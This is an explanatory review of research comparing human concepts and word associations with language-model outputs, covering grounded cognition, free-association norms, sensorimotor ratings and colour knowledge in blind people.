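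Researchers have found a similar pattern in word recognition. People recognise a word faster if they have just read a related one, an effect called *priming*. *The Primacy of Experience in Language Processing* reports that text-based similarity predicted the size of this effect only where it agreed with experience-based similarity. It also notes that a different kind of text-based model might do better.

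Swiderski, Bohland and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Level Semantic Representations Remain Decodable in Chronic Post-Stroke Aphasia*, tested six people with aphasia, a language impairment caused by their strokes, and eight healthy adults. The participants looked at 57 pictures, such as a carrot or a harp, and silently thought of features for each. In both groups, the model with 48 experience ratings again matched brain activity better than the text-based models. If concepts were mainly records of how words occur together, damage to language might disturb them more. But the groups were small, the aphasia was mild to moderate, and the task began with pictures, which probably favours a model that includes visual features.

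Other studies give text a larger role. *Experientially-grounded and distributional semantic vectors uncover dissociable representations of conceptual categories* reports that text-based and experiential models matched activity in partly different areas of the brain. Both kinds matched activity in left frontal and temporal areas for words about actions, but only models that included experience matched activity in the left fusiform and angular gyri for words about objects.

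*Indirect experiential grounding* used a text-based model to measure how similar abstract scientific concepts are to one another, and found the same similarities in the activity of visual and motor areas. People rarely experience such concepts directly, so they presumably learn them mainly through language. If language-based knowledge can shape activity in visual cortex, activity there does not show that a person learned a word by seeing what it refers to.

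### Does the brain's sensory activity make up the meaning?

In 2008 the psychologists Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza raised what has become the main objection to grounded cognition, that activity in sensory or motor areas may follow understanding without being part of it. Reading the word "lemon" can make your mouth water, but someone whose mouth stays dry understands the word just as well. Similarly, the brain might first work out what "kick" means and then activate the areas that move the legs.

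A brain scan can show that an area is active, but it cannot easily show whether the person needed that area to understand the word. A stronger test would interfere with a sensory or motor area, or study people who never had the relevant experience. People blind from birth, for instance, learn colour words without ever seeing colours.

Mahon later defended a compromise in which amodal symbols are central and simulations play a supporting part. Barsalou replies that there is little, if any, compelling evidence for amodal symbols in the human brain, and he thinks it is hard to explain how humans came to have them if other animals do not. The brain evidence doesn't settle this dispute. Fernandino and colleagues' results count against the view that concepts are wholly arbitrary symbols, since the symbol for "plate" would then have no reason to resemble the one for "frisbee". But the brain could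 record that plates are round and flat in some abstract code without re-enacting the sight of a plate, and their method would find the same similarities. Fernandino and colleagues say they tested what information the brain holds about concepts, not how it holds that information.

*Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024) distinguishes strong concept empiricism, the view that sensory experience or representation partly makes up all concepts, from weak concept empiricism, the view that it partly makes up some of them. It is easy to accept that sensory experience partly makes up the concept "red", but much harder to say which sensory experience would partly make up "two". Chalmers reports a consensus that people use both sensory and amodal representations, and that the evidence from mathematics strongly favours amodal ones. Barsalou would dispute the second point. He points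 out that classic theories have also had surprisingly little success with abstract concepts, and he thinks that grounded accounts of them are better developed.

The experiments support the weak view fairly well. Photographs and emotion ratings improve predictions of people's judgments, and brain responses to words match similarities in experience more closely than similarities in simple text-based models. But the experiments don't show that every concept needs the senses. Chalmers adds that even if the strong view were proven in humans, we would learn little about other kinds of mind. He also notes that Barsalou himself allows that an AI system might have amodal concepts.

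## Free association in people and in models

People's word associations seem to carry information about how things look and feel that simple text-based models partly lack. Modern language models can do the association task themselves, so researchers have given them the same cues as people and compared the answers.

### The Small World of Words

Most of these comparisons use one collection of human answers, from an online project called the Small World of Words. Between 2011 and 2018, about 90,000 English speakers each saw 14 to 18 cues, one at a time, and typed the first three words that came to mind for each cue. The published English set covers more than 12,000 cues, with answers from 100 people for each. De Deyne and colleagues built their association-based model from an earlier stage of the same collection.

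The volunteers were 36 years old on average, and about four fifths of those who stated their education had a university degree. The project now runs in 20 languages, including German. Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues (2026) report in *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* that 65% of participants in the German sample who stated their education had a degree, compared with 33% of adults in Germany. The people compared with the models are therefore more educated than people in general.

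The basic measure for such data is *associative strength*, the share of people who gave a particular first response to a cue:

strength(cue, response) = people who gave this first response / people who gave any first response

For "beach", 47% of people answered "sand", so the strength of "sand" is 0.47. People gave 30 different first responses to "beach", and the other 29 shared the remaining 53%, an average of less than 2% each. Some cues have many weak responses and no strong one.

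### How a model takes the test

A person usually answers a cue once, but researchers can give a model the same cue repeatedly. In *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral, Meta's Llama 3 and Anthropic's Haiku for the first three words they associated with each cue. They gave each model every cue 100 times, treating each run as one participant, and collected more than 3 million responses per model.

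In *Human-likeness of LLMs in the Mental Lexicon*, Xiao, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to make model runs resemble individual participants. For each of about 1.06 million trials by native English speakers, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and a larger Llama model the same cue and told them to answer as someone of that participant's age, gender, education, dialect and location.

Runs with identical instructions differ only because the model draws each token at random from its probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance matters. If the model gives a token probability p, sampling at temperature T uses p^(1/T) instead, rescaled so that the probabilities still add up to 1. Suppose that a model has only three possible answers to "beach", with the probabilities in the middle row:

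| Temperature | sand | sea | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

At temperatures near zero, the model gives almost the same answer every time, and high temperatures let unlikely answers through. The number of different answers therefore depends on the temperature, which Abramski and colleagues do not state. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, point out this gap and report tests at four temperatures. They used 490 cues from the Small World of Words, 100 runs per cue, and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, the largest of the three.

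### Variety and typicality

In 100 runs at temperature 1, Mistral gave 17 different first responses to "beach", Llama gave 4 and Qwen gave 1. People gave 30. "Sand" made up 49% of Mistral's answers, 31% of Llama's and 100% of Qwen's. Mistral is closest to people on this cue because it gives their most common response, "sand", about as often as they do and also gives a range of others.

The other studies also found less variety in models. Across all cues, Abramski and colleagues counted 116,640 different responses from people, 105,367 from Llama 3, 41,369 from Mistral and only 15,275 from Haiku. Llama 3's total is close to the human one, but the totals include nonsense. Mistral, for example, often answered "input" or "output", presumably because those words appeared in the layout of the prompt.

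Xiao and colleagues measured variety by *entropy*, which is 0 bits when everyone gives the same answer and 3 bits when eight answers are equally common. Each extra bit corresponds to twice as many equally common answers. Both of their models averaged about 2.9 bits less than people, equivalent to less than one-seventh as many equally common answers.

A model that gives fewer answers could still give the ones people usually give, so Rodriguez and colleagues also measured *typicality*, or how popular a model's answers are among people. For each response, they subtracted the average associative strength of all the responses people gave to that cue from the response's own strength, then divided by the standard deviation of those people's response strengths. They assigned a strength of zero to any response that no person gave.

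As an invented example, suppose 100 people respond to "lemon" with "sour" (60 people), "yellow" (20), "juice" (10), "tree" (5) and "tart" (5). The average strength is 20% and the standard deviation is 20.7 points, so "sour" scores (60 − 20) / 20.7 = 1.9 and "tree" scores −0.7. The average score over all 100 people is 1.0, because many of them gave less popular answers. A model that says "sour" every time scores 1.9, which makes it "more typical" than any group of real people would be.

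These are the averages over the 490 cues:

| Respondent | Temperature | Different first responses per cue | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 38.4 | 1.67 |
| Mistral | 0.3 | 2.9 | 1.62 |
| Mistral | 1 | 14.5 | 1.50 |
| Mistral | 2 | 33.8 | 0.63 |
| Llama | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.07 |
| Llama | 1 | 6.8 | 1.81 |
| Llama | 2 | 27.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.60 |
| Qwen | 1 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| Qwen | 2 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

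Raising the temperature makes Mistral and Llama almost as varied as people, but most of the added answers are ones that few or no people give, so typicality falls. No setting gave a model both human variety and human typicality. Qwen hardly changes, because its top answer is so much more probable than the others that it rarely gives another, even at a temperature of 2. Rodriguez and colleagues compare Qwen to a single "prototypical" person who always gives the most popular answer. They attribute Qwen's behaviour to its size, but Qwen also had a different developer and different training data, and three models are too few to separate these causes.

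### Where people and models agree

People and models are much more alike in how the frequency of their responses depends on the frequency of the cue. Both tend to answer a rare cue with a more common word and a very common cue with a rarer one, but the models' responses tend to be more common. People's responses are typically about as frequent as the cue, while Qwen's are nearly five times as frequent, although this difference is small compared with the spread within each group.

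Rodriguez and colleagues found that both people and models tend to answer an abstract word with a more concrete one. When the cue was abstract, people gave more concrete answers than the models did, as in the Slovene study, where people answered "dangerous" with "dog". But the average difference between people and models was tiny.

Associations from models also predict other human behaviour. Xiao and colleagues followed chains of each model's associations, as De Deyne and colleagues had done with people's, and compared the results with people's judgments of similarity in three standard sets. GPT-4o's associations did about as well as people's own associations on all three sets, and Llama's did so on one. This complicates the earlier finding that human associations beat text-based vectors, because a model trained largely on text can apparently produce associations that are nearly as useful.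 (The human associations have been public for years, and the models may have seen some of them in training.)

Abramski and colleagues ran a similar check by simulating priming on networks of associations. The results correlated with people's reaction times at −0.63 for the human network and between −0.61 and −0.66 for the models' networks. The correlations are negative because stronger links go with shorter times. The test was easy, though. It paired each of 50 words with one related and one unrelated word, such as "reef" and "snob" for "coral", and almost any sensible network would tell those apart.

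Models also reproduce a gender bias found in people's associations. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) reanalysed existing association data and found that both people and models gave more male-associated responses to abstract cues than to concrete ones. They found the same pattern in online text, so models could have learned it there.

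### How much overlap to expect

Several studies report that models and people often give different associations. Song, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Which Model Mimics Human Mental Lexicon Better?*, asked GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 to list thirty associates for each of 11,431 cues, strongest first. The models' top word matched people's most common response for 30%, 36% and 32% of the cues, respectively. Static word vectors, an older method, matched for only about 5%, but even 36% looks low.

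It may not be low. Only 47% of people give "sand", the most common response to "beach" (its associative strength), so a person chosen at random would match it only 47% of the time. In Rodriguez and colleagues' sample, 100 people gave 38 different first responses to the average cue. Even if 37 of those responses came from one person each, at most 63 people could have given the most common response, and usually far fewer do. Song and colleagues used older norms, so this limit is only a guide, but it suggests that an ordinary person would also miss the most common response for many cues.

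A model that stands for a whole group needs to be compared with the human ceiling instead. Researchers usually estimate this ceiling by repeatedly splitting the participants in half and correlating the halves. Half a group gives noisier averages than a full one, so they correct the correlation r with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r). For example, a correlation of 0.80 between halves implies a ceiling of 0.89. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), in which people and models list properties of concepts, reports a ceiling of about 0.92, estimated this way. Song and colleagues do not report a ceiling.

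The missing ceiling matters even more for rare answers. Abramski and colleagues linked each cue to its responses and dropped the links that only one person, or one run, had produced. Among words that appeared in both networks, 69% of the human links were missing from Mistral's, 70% from Llama 3's and 84% from Haiku's. But if 2% of all English speakers would answer a certain cue with a certain word, the chance that at least two of 100 new people would give that word is only about 60%, so roughly four in ten such links would be missing from a second human network built the same way. The models probably differ from people by more than that, since they also miss stronger links, but measuring how much more would require a second group of people.

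The wording of the instructions also changes the results. Song and colleagues asked the models to pick the most related pair from each of De Deyne and colleagues' sets of three words. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with people's most common choice on about 51% of the sets with brief instructions and on 75% with detailed instructions and examples. GPT-4.1's agreement rose from 62% to 68%. A low score may therefore reflect the instructions as much as the model's associations.

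### A hundred runs and a hundred people

*Brands, networks, communities*, a study of brand names, notes that collections of word associations always combine answers from more than one person. The 100 people who responded to "beach" include some who grew up by the sea and some who burn easily. When 100 runs of a model replace them, all the answers come from one set of probabilities. But a base model learns to predict text by millions of writers, and its uncertainty about the next word partly reflects differences between them. In principle, its runs could reproduce the percentages in the human data for every cue.

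Even a model that matched the human percentages for every cue would not recreate a population of individuals. A surfer might answer "beach" with "waves" and "board" with "wax" because both answers draw on the same person's experience, but separate runs of a model have no such connection. Telling the model whom to imitate might help, but the descriptions Xiao and colleagues used had little effect on variety. People with bachelor's degrees gave clearly more varied responses than those who had finished only high school. GPT-4o showed about a seventh of that difference, and Llama showed none. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that age, gender and education may give a model too little information.

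Each person typically answers a cue only once, so the human data don't show how much of the variety comes from differences between people and how much from one person giving different answers on different days. Perhaps a single model should be compared with one person tested repeatedly, whose answers might be less varied than the group's and closer to the model's.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that models lack the range of human associations because they have no sensory experience. Their experiment cannot test this. GPT-4o learned from images and sound as well as text, but its answers were barely more varied than those of Llama, which learned only from text. This is weak evidence against the suggestion because the two models differ in many other ways. The effect of temperature is stronger evidence against it, since raising the temperature took Mistral from 3 different answers per cue to 34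 without giving the model any sensory experience.

Missing experience should affect which answers a model gives more than how many different ones. A model that has never felt heat might seldom answer "beach" with "hot" or "sunburn", however varied its other answers are. Qwen always answers "sand", so its answers don't vary at all, but "sand" is also the answer that people who have been to a beach give most often. To look for an effect of experience, researchers have to sort the answers by kind, using cues whose meaning depends on the senses, the body or the emotions.

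## Physical concepts: sensation and movement

Researchers can look for effects of experience more directly with ratings than with free association, because they can ask about one sense or one part of the body at a time. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four language models the questions used to collect the Glasgow and Lancaster norms and compared the answers with people's.

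The study sorted the questions into three domains. The sensory domain has the six Lancaster questions about perception, including interoception, and the motor domain has the five about parts of the body. The non-sensorimotor domain has seven Glasgow scales: valence, arousal, dominance (how much a word makes you feel in control), size, association with men or women, concreteness, and imageability (how easily a word brings an image to mind). "Non-sensorimotor" means only that these questions don't name a sense or a body part, since imageability has something to do with sight. The sensory and motor comparisons covered the 4,442 words that appear in both sets of norms.

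GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro were also trained on images. When Xu and colleagues gave the OpenAI models the Lancaster questions, the models kept replying that they had no body and could not experience anything. So the researchers changed "to what extent do you experience" to "to what extent do human beings experience". The new wording tests how well a model can predict people's reports of their experience, without requiring the model to have experiences itself.

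### The fall from domain to domain

Xu and colleagues first compared each model's average ratings with people's. GPT-4's ratings correlated very strongly with people's for valence and concreteness (0.93 for both) and imageability (0.91), but less strongly for touch (0.76) and actions of the hand or arm (0.66). All four models did significantly worse on the sensory and motor questions than on the others.

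Because people also disagree with one another, Xu and colleagues made a second comparison using individuals. They correlated the ratings of pairs of people who had judged the same words, then correlated single runs of each model with single people. If a model predicts a person about as well as another person does, its correlations with people should be no lower than those between people. With four models and seven non-sensorimotor questions, there were 28 comparisons in that domain, 24 in the sensory domain and 20 in the motor domain.

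| Domain | Comparisons with no detectable shortfall, all models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

The other three models fell short on every sensory and motor question. GPT-4's performance also declined from one domain to the next, but much less steeply. For taste, the average correlation between GPT-3.5 and a person was 2.8 standard deviations below the average between two people, while GPT-4's was only 0.05 below. GPT-4's biggest shortfall was in hearing.

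The Glasgow data supplied 22,730 pairs of people, but the Lancaster data supplied only 105 usable pairs for each sense and 196 for each part of the body, because each rater had seen so few of the chosen words. A shortfall is harder to detect in a small sample, which should have raised the counts for the sensory and motor domains. They were lower anyway, so the fall is probably real. But this test is easier to pass than reaching the human ceiling, because a model only has to agree with one person as well as another person does, and a single rater's judgments are noisy. GPT-4 agreed with individuals about valence better than they agreed with one another, presumably because its answers resemble an average of many people's.

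When Xu and colleagues controlled for how concrete the words were, the pattern of correlations hardly changed, so the fall doesn't mean that models do badly on words for physical things. The same model can do well when asked how pleasant flowers are and badly when asked how much people use their torsos with flowers.

### Comparing whole sets of words

Comparing ratings one question at a time can miss how the answers fit together. In an example from Xu and colleagues, "pasta" and "roses" might both get high ratings for smell, but people still think of pasta as more like noodles than like roses, because pasta and noodles also look and taste alike. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which Fernandino and colleagues used to compare brain scans with models of meaning, considers all the questions in a domain together.

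Suppose that a person and a model gave these ratings from 0 to 5 (the numbers are invented):

| | Person: sight, smell, taste | Model: sight, smell, taste |
|---|---|---|
| pasta | 4, 4, 5 | 4, 4, 2 |
| noodles | 4, 3, 5 | 4, 2, 2 |
| roses | 5, 5, 0 | 4, 5, 1 |

Each row of three ratings is a short vector. The distance between two words is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their ratings. For the person, "pasta" and "roses" are √(1² + 1² + 5²) = 5.2 apart. These are all the distances:

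| Pair | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| pasta, noodles | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| pasta, roses | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| noodles, roses | 5.5 | 3.2 |

The last step is to correlate the two columns of distances by rank. The person's closest pair is pasta and noodles, while the model's is pasta and roses, so the correlation is only 0.5. The person and the model rated pasta equally high for smell, and comparing smell ratings alone would have missed most of the mismatch. In the real analysis, each list had at least 50 words, and Xu and colleagues rescaled the ratings so that no question counted for more just because its answers varied more.

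All four models did clearly worse on movement than on non-sensorimotor concepts, but only the two Google models also did much worse on the senses. For the two OpenAI models, the average correlation was about 0.21 lower in the motor domain than in the non-sensorimotor domain, but only about 0.02 lower in the sensory domain. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower in both.

Xu and colleagues suggest that people describe movements less often in writing, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. Another possible reason is that people answer the motor questions less consistently, and no model can closely match answers that vary from one group of people to the next. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, asked native speakers of Mandarin the same eleven questions. The consistency of their ratings,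 where 1 is perfect, was 0.93 for sight but only 0.78 for the torso and 0.70 for the head.

### Did images help?

If missing experience causes the gap, training on images should help most with questions related to sight. Xu and colleagues measured how closely people's ratings on each scale followed their ratings for sight. The correlation was 0.69 for imageability, 0.62 for concreteness and almost zero for taste and the torso. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales closest to sight, and closeness to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement. The figure was 26% for the same comparison between Gemini and PaLM. The models trained on images also matched people better on touch, perhaps because things that are easy to see are often easy to touch.

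However, GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on images, and OpenAI has not published the details. GPT-3.5 was also especially poor on sight and imageability, so any better model had more room to improve there.

*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which can also process sound and video. GPT-4o's ratings for sight matched people's much less closely, with a correlation of 0.44 against GPT-4's 0.69. This undermines the idea that each added sense brings a model closer to people. It doesn't show that images are useless, because the two models also differ in ways that OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

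### What the ratings measure

Lee and colleagues used 3,611 Lancaster words and the six questions about perception. To see how well people agree, they split the raters for each word into two groups of ten and correlated the groups' averages. The last column shows the estimated agreement for the full set of about twenty raters, using the Spearman–Brown correction.

| Sense | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Ten people with ten others | Corrected |
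|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Touch | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Interoception | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Sight | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Smell | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Taste | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 agrees with people on taste, smell and sight as well as people agree with one another. That is true for groups of ten, but by the corrected figures GPT-4 agrees with people less than they agree with one another on every sense. The table also shows that taste is hard for everyone to rate. The average word got only 0.38 out of 5, and people have no consistent way to rank words like "ladder" and "Tuesday" by taste.

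The largest disagreements between models and people are more informative than the averages. People rated "vineyard" mainly as something you see. The models rated it just as high for sight, but also rated it high for smell and moderate for taste and touch. They rated "clothier" high for touch, apparently because clothiers handle fabric, and "nostril" high for smell, although you don't usually perceive a nostril by smelling it. In about two thirds of the disagreements that Lee and colleagues examined, as in these examples, a model gave high ratings to several related senses where people picked one or two.

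Other disagreements seem to depend on how people come across things in daily life. The models rated "saline" high for taste, and it is salty, but most people know it from hospitals and rated it low. People rated "wheat" high for taste, probably thinking of bread, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o rated it lower, treating it as raw grain. People rated "leukemia" higher for interoception than the models did. The Slovene experiment showed a similar difference.

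It isn't always clear that human raters are right. A vineyard has a smell, but a rater who has never visited one may not think of it. A model that differs from the average rater could be wrong about the senses, or it could be answering more thoroughly than a paid rater who has many more words to rate.

### Has the gap narrowed?

The largest improvement came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Lee and colleagues found no correlation between GPT-3.5's ratings for touch and people's (−0.10), but a correlation of 0.70 for GPT-4. The evidence on later models is mixed. Xu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3, a strong open model from the end of 2024, which did about as well as GPT-4 and had the same weakness on sensory and motor questions.

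In *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1 to rate 695 words that children learn early, such as "milk", "hug" and "moo", on 21 features. All four models' ratings had correlations above 0.82 with people's ratings for concreteness, imageability and how easily a person can physically interact with a thing. The features on which at least two models were least like people included interoception and actions of the leg, head, mouth and torso. They also included arousal and dominance, so the models didn't simply do well on mental features and badly on bodily ones.

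Hand actions were not in that group, and GPT-4 also passed Xu and colleagues' test for the hand or arm. This makes sense if writers often mention what people do with their hands, such as picking up a cup, but seldom mention how they move their torsos. GPT-4 passed for the head as well, but two people may agree so little about head movements that a model can easily reach the same level of agreement.

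*Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) tested the newest models in these studies, ten open models that include Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Their ratings correlated with people's at between 0.48 and 0.67, averaged over fourteen scales. Five of those scales concern the senses and none concerns movement, so the average can't show whether the sensory gap has closed. The study also found that one model's results are a poor guide to another's. On the sensory scales, about 14% of all the variation in ratings came from individual models rating particular words differently from the other models, even after allowing for models that generally rate high or low.

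The method matters at least as much. Lee and colleagues and Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026, *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*) tested the same version of GPT-4o-mini on ratings for sight. Lee and colleagues gave it the full instructions that people had received, averaged ten answers and found a correlation of 0.33. Wu and colleagues asked a single short question for each sense, took one answer at a temperature of zero and found −0.08. The two studies also used different words. A change of 0.1 or 0.2 between one year's model and the next therefore means little unless the words and instructions stay the same.

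The gap has narrowed for the senses but is still clear for movement. These studies don't include the strongest models of late 2026, so the gap may be smaller now. The Lancaster norms may also have been in the models' training data, which would make their ratings look more human.

### How much was in the text already?

Wu and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. In the RSA, its correlation with people rose from 0.19 to 0.72. A version trained only on Dutch words, and only on questions about the senses, reached 0.58 on English words. That version also improved on movement, which its extra training had not covered, from about 0.11 to 0.35. Training on multiple-choice questions about the senses improved the model's ratings only a little.

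This training gave the model people's ratings of some of the words, on a scale from 0 to 5, but no experience of seeing or hearing. To rate the other words, the model could use only what it had already learned about them. Much of the information that seemed to be missing must therefore have been in the model already, and the extra training taught it how people turn that information into ratings. Taste improved least, from 0.36 to 0.56. Wu and colleagues think this is because people rated most words below 1 for taste, which left little to learn from.

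GPT-4o-mini had learned from images too, so its success doesn't show what text alone contains. Chen and colleagues avoided that problem by using static word vectors, which other researchers had made from Chinese web pages and news. They predicted each rating as a weighted sum of the numbers in a word's vector:

predicted rating = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Here v₁, v₂ and so on are the numbers in the vector. The method chooses the weights w and the constant b to fit people's ratings, with a penalty for large weights to avoid fitting chance patterns in the data. It learned the weights from nine tenths of the words and predicted ratings for the remaining tenth, repeating this until every word had a prediction. The correlation between predicted ratings and people's ratings averaged 0.62 over the eleven questions, ranging from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for sight.

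For "breakfast", people gave an average of 4.5 for taste and 3.9 for smell, and the method predicted 3.0 and 2.3. For "longing", people gave 4.2 for interoception, and the method predicted 3.6. So it found the right senses but underestimated the strongest ones. The vectors contain no images, though the method still needed people's ratings to find the weights. The results fit Louwerse's hypothesis that language comes to reflect how things look, sound and feel, at least roughly.

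*Words that make SENSE* (2026) used word vectors to make predictions about made-up words and compared them with people's choices. The two matched fairly well for hearing (0.69), sight, taste and the torso, but not for touch, smell, the head or the mouth. People can't have experienced the thing a made-up word stands for, so they must have relied on something else, such as the word's sound or its resemblance to real words.

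### Judging how alike two sensations are

An earlier study seems to contradict Xu and colleagues. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar two sensations are from a written description. For pitch, the description was the frequency of each tone, and for colour, it was the code that web pages use. The six "modalities" are really three senses, because pitch, loudness, timbre and speech consonants all belong to hearing. These are the correlations with people for the best model in each case:

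| Modality | Best model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | GPT-4 | 0.84 |
| Consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

People's own agreement on consonants was only 0.63, so the figure for consonants is better than it looks. All three models, including the two that had learned only from text, scored above 0.6 on pitch, loudness and colour. Western listeners hear two tones an octave apart, where one has twice the frequency of the other, as more alike than tones that are slightly closer together. The models' ratings also jumped at the octave. Marjieh and colleagues had collected the pitch judgements themselves, so the models could not have seen them in training. The models' ratings still matched people's after the researchers shifted each frequency slightly so that it no longer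 corresponded to any standard note.

GPT-4 improved on the other models by about as much for pitch and taste as for colour, which is further evidence that its training on images was not the main reason for its better ratings.

Both results can be right because text describes some facts about sensation much better than others. Writers on music explain that an octave is a ratio of two to one and that notes an octave apart sound alike. Writers on phonetics explain which consonants a speaker makes with the lips. When Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its judgements, its answers mentioned octaves, ratios and places of articulation, which suggests that it used this kind of knowledge, although a model's explanation doesn't prove how it reached an answer. But hardly anyone writes down how strongly people experience thunder by hearing compared with sight. A model has to infer this from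 how people use the word, and then estimate how they would rate it on a scale from 0 to 5.

The differences within Marjieh and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The models did very well on loudness, which is a simple ordering in decibels. They did worst on timbre, the hard-to-describe quality that makes an oboe sound different from a clarinet at the same pitch. Xu and colleagues' RSA also concerns relations, such as the one between pasta and noodles, but it calculates them from ratings of strength, so any errors in the ratings carry over to the relations.

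Another difference between the tasks that may matter just as much is that Marjieh and colleagues showed the models three examples of people's ratings before each question, while Xu and colleagues showed none. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that showing models people's ratings can help a lot, although Hagihara and Miyazawa gave their models up to half of people's ratings as a guide and saw no clear improvement.

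Marjieh and colleagues didn't test touch, smell or movement. Text contains no ratio or unit for how similar a shrug is to a nod. If the explanation is right, models should do worse at judging such pairs than pairs of musical notes, even with the same instructions and number of examples.

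## Colour: a test case

Colour was one of the sensations that language models judged best from written descriptions, even when they had learned only from text. It is also a good test of what language can teach about a sense the learner lacks. Someone who can't see a lemon can still smell it and feel its shape, but can't learn its colour from any other sense. *Consensus Paper* (2023), a review of research on abstract concepts, gives the example of a blind person matching a shirt to trousers, who has to rely on what other people say. Yet people write about colour all the time. Colour scientists have also measured how different any two colours look, so researchers can compare a learner's knowledge with how colours look as well as with people's ratings of words.

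Researchers can also compare models with people who are blind from birth, and with the many more who can't tell certain colours apart. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* reports that about 8% of men and 0.6% of women of European origin have red-green colour blindness. These people may confuse red with brown, or pink with grey, although they grow up hearing the same colour words as everyone else. People born blind learn about colour through language, as a text-only model does, but they can also hear, touch and move. If a model fails where they succeed, its lack of sight can't be the whole reason.

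### What people born blind know

In the 1980s Landau and Gleitman described Kelli, a blind four-year-old who knew that colours belong to physical things and that people can perceive them only with their eyes. The philosopher John Locke had argued that no explanation could enable a blind person to understand colour. He thought such a person might learn that marigolds are yellow and take "yellow" to mean how marigolds feel. Kelli's case shows that he was at least partly wrong.

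Blind adults also know which colours are alike. To test this, researchers ask people how similar the two words are in every pair from a list of colour words. They then use *multidimensional scaling*, which places the words on a map so that similar words are close together. Sighted people's judgments usually produce a circle that runs from red through orange, yellow, green and blue to violet, which lies next to red. Saysani and colleagues compared blind and sighted people in this way in 2018. After reviewing their work and similar studies, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* that blind and sighted adults share knowledge of which colours are alike. The match isn't perfect in every experiment, and some blind people's maps are less regular than sighted people's.

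Colour-blind people are the clearest evidence that this knowledge can come from language, because they know that red and green are very different colours even though the two look similar to them. When researchers gave them only the names of colours, their similarity judgments produced the usual colour circle. When they judged the colours themselves, reds and greens fell close together and the circle was lost.

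Blind people share some looser colour associations too. Sighted people tend to think of red as heavier than yellow. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who had been blind from an early age agreed, but less strongly. So people seem to learn some of this association through language, and sight seems to strengthen it.

### Why the colours of animals are hard to learn

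A person can know how colours relate to one another without knowing the colour of a panda. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print. The participants sorted the cards into piles by similarity of shape, then of skin texture, then of colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that put the two in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' results. They also compared each person with the sighted group.

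| Sorted by | How easy to describe | Blind group with sighted group | One blind person with sighted group | One sighted person with sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

The second column scores the sighted people's descriptions of their piles, and the score is higher when they used few words and agreed on them. Blind people did worst on colour, which is the easiest feature to put into words. They should have done best on it if they learned what animals look like mainly by remembering descriptions. They also hardly agreed with one another about colour, with an average correlation of 0.18 between each person and the rest of the group.

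Kim and colleagues think that blind people mostly work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers. When asked to pick the odd one out by shape from a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, most sighted participants chose the parrot and most blind participants chose the giraffe. Over half of the blind participants also said that sharks have scales, a reasonable guess about a fish. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily. This kind of inference fails for colour because polar bears, sheep and swans are all white but have little else in common.

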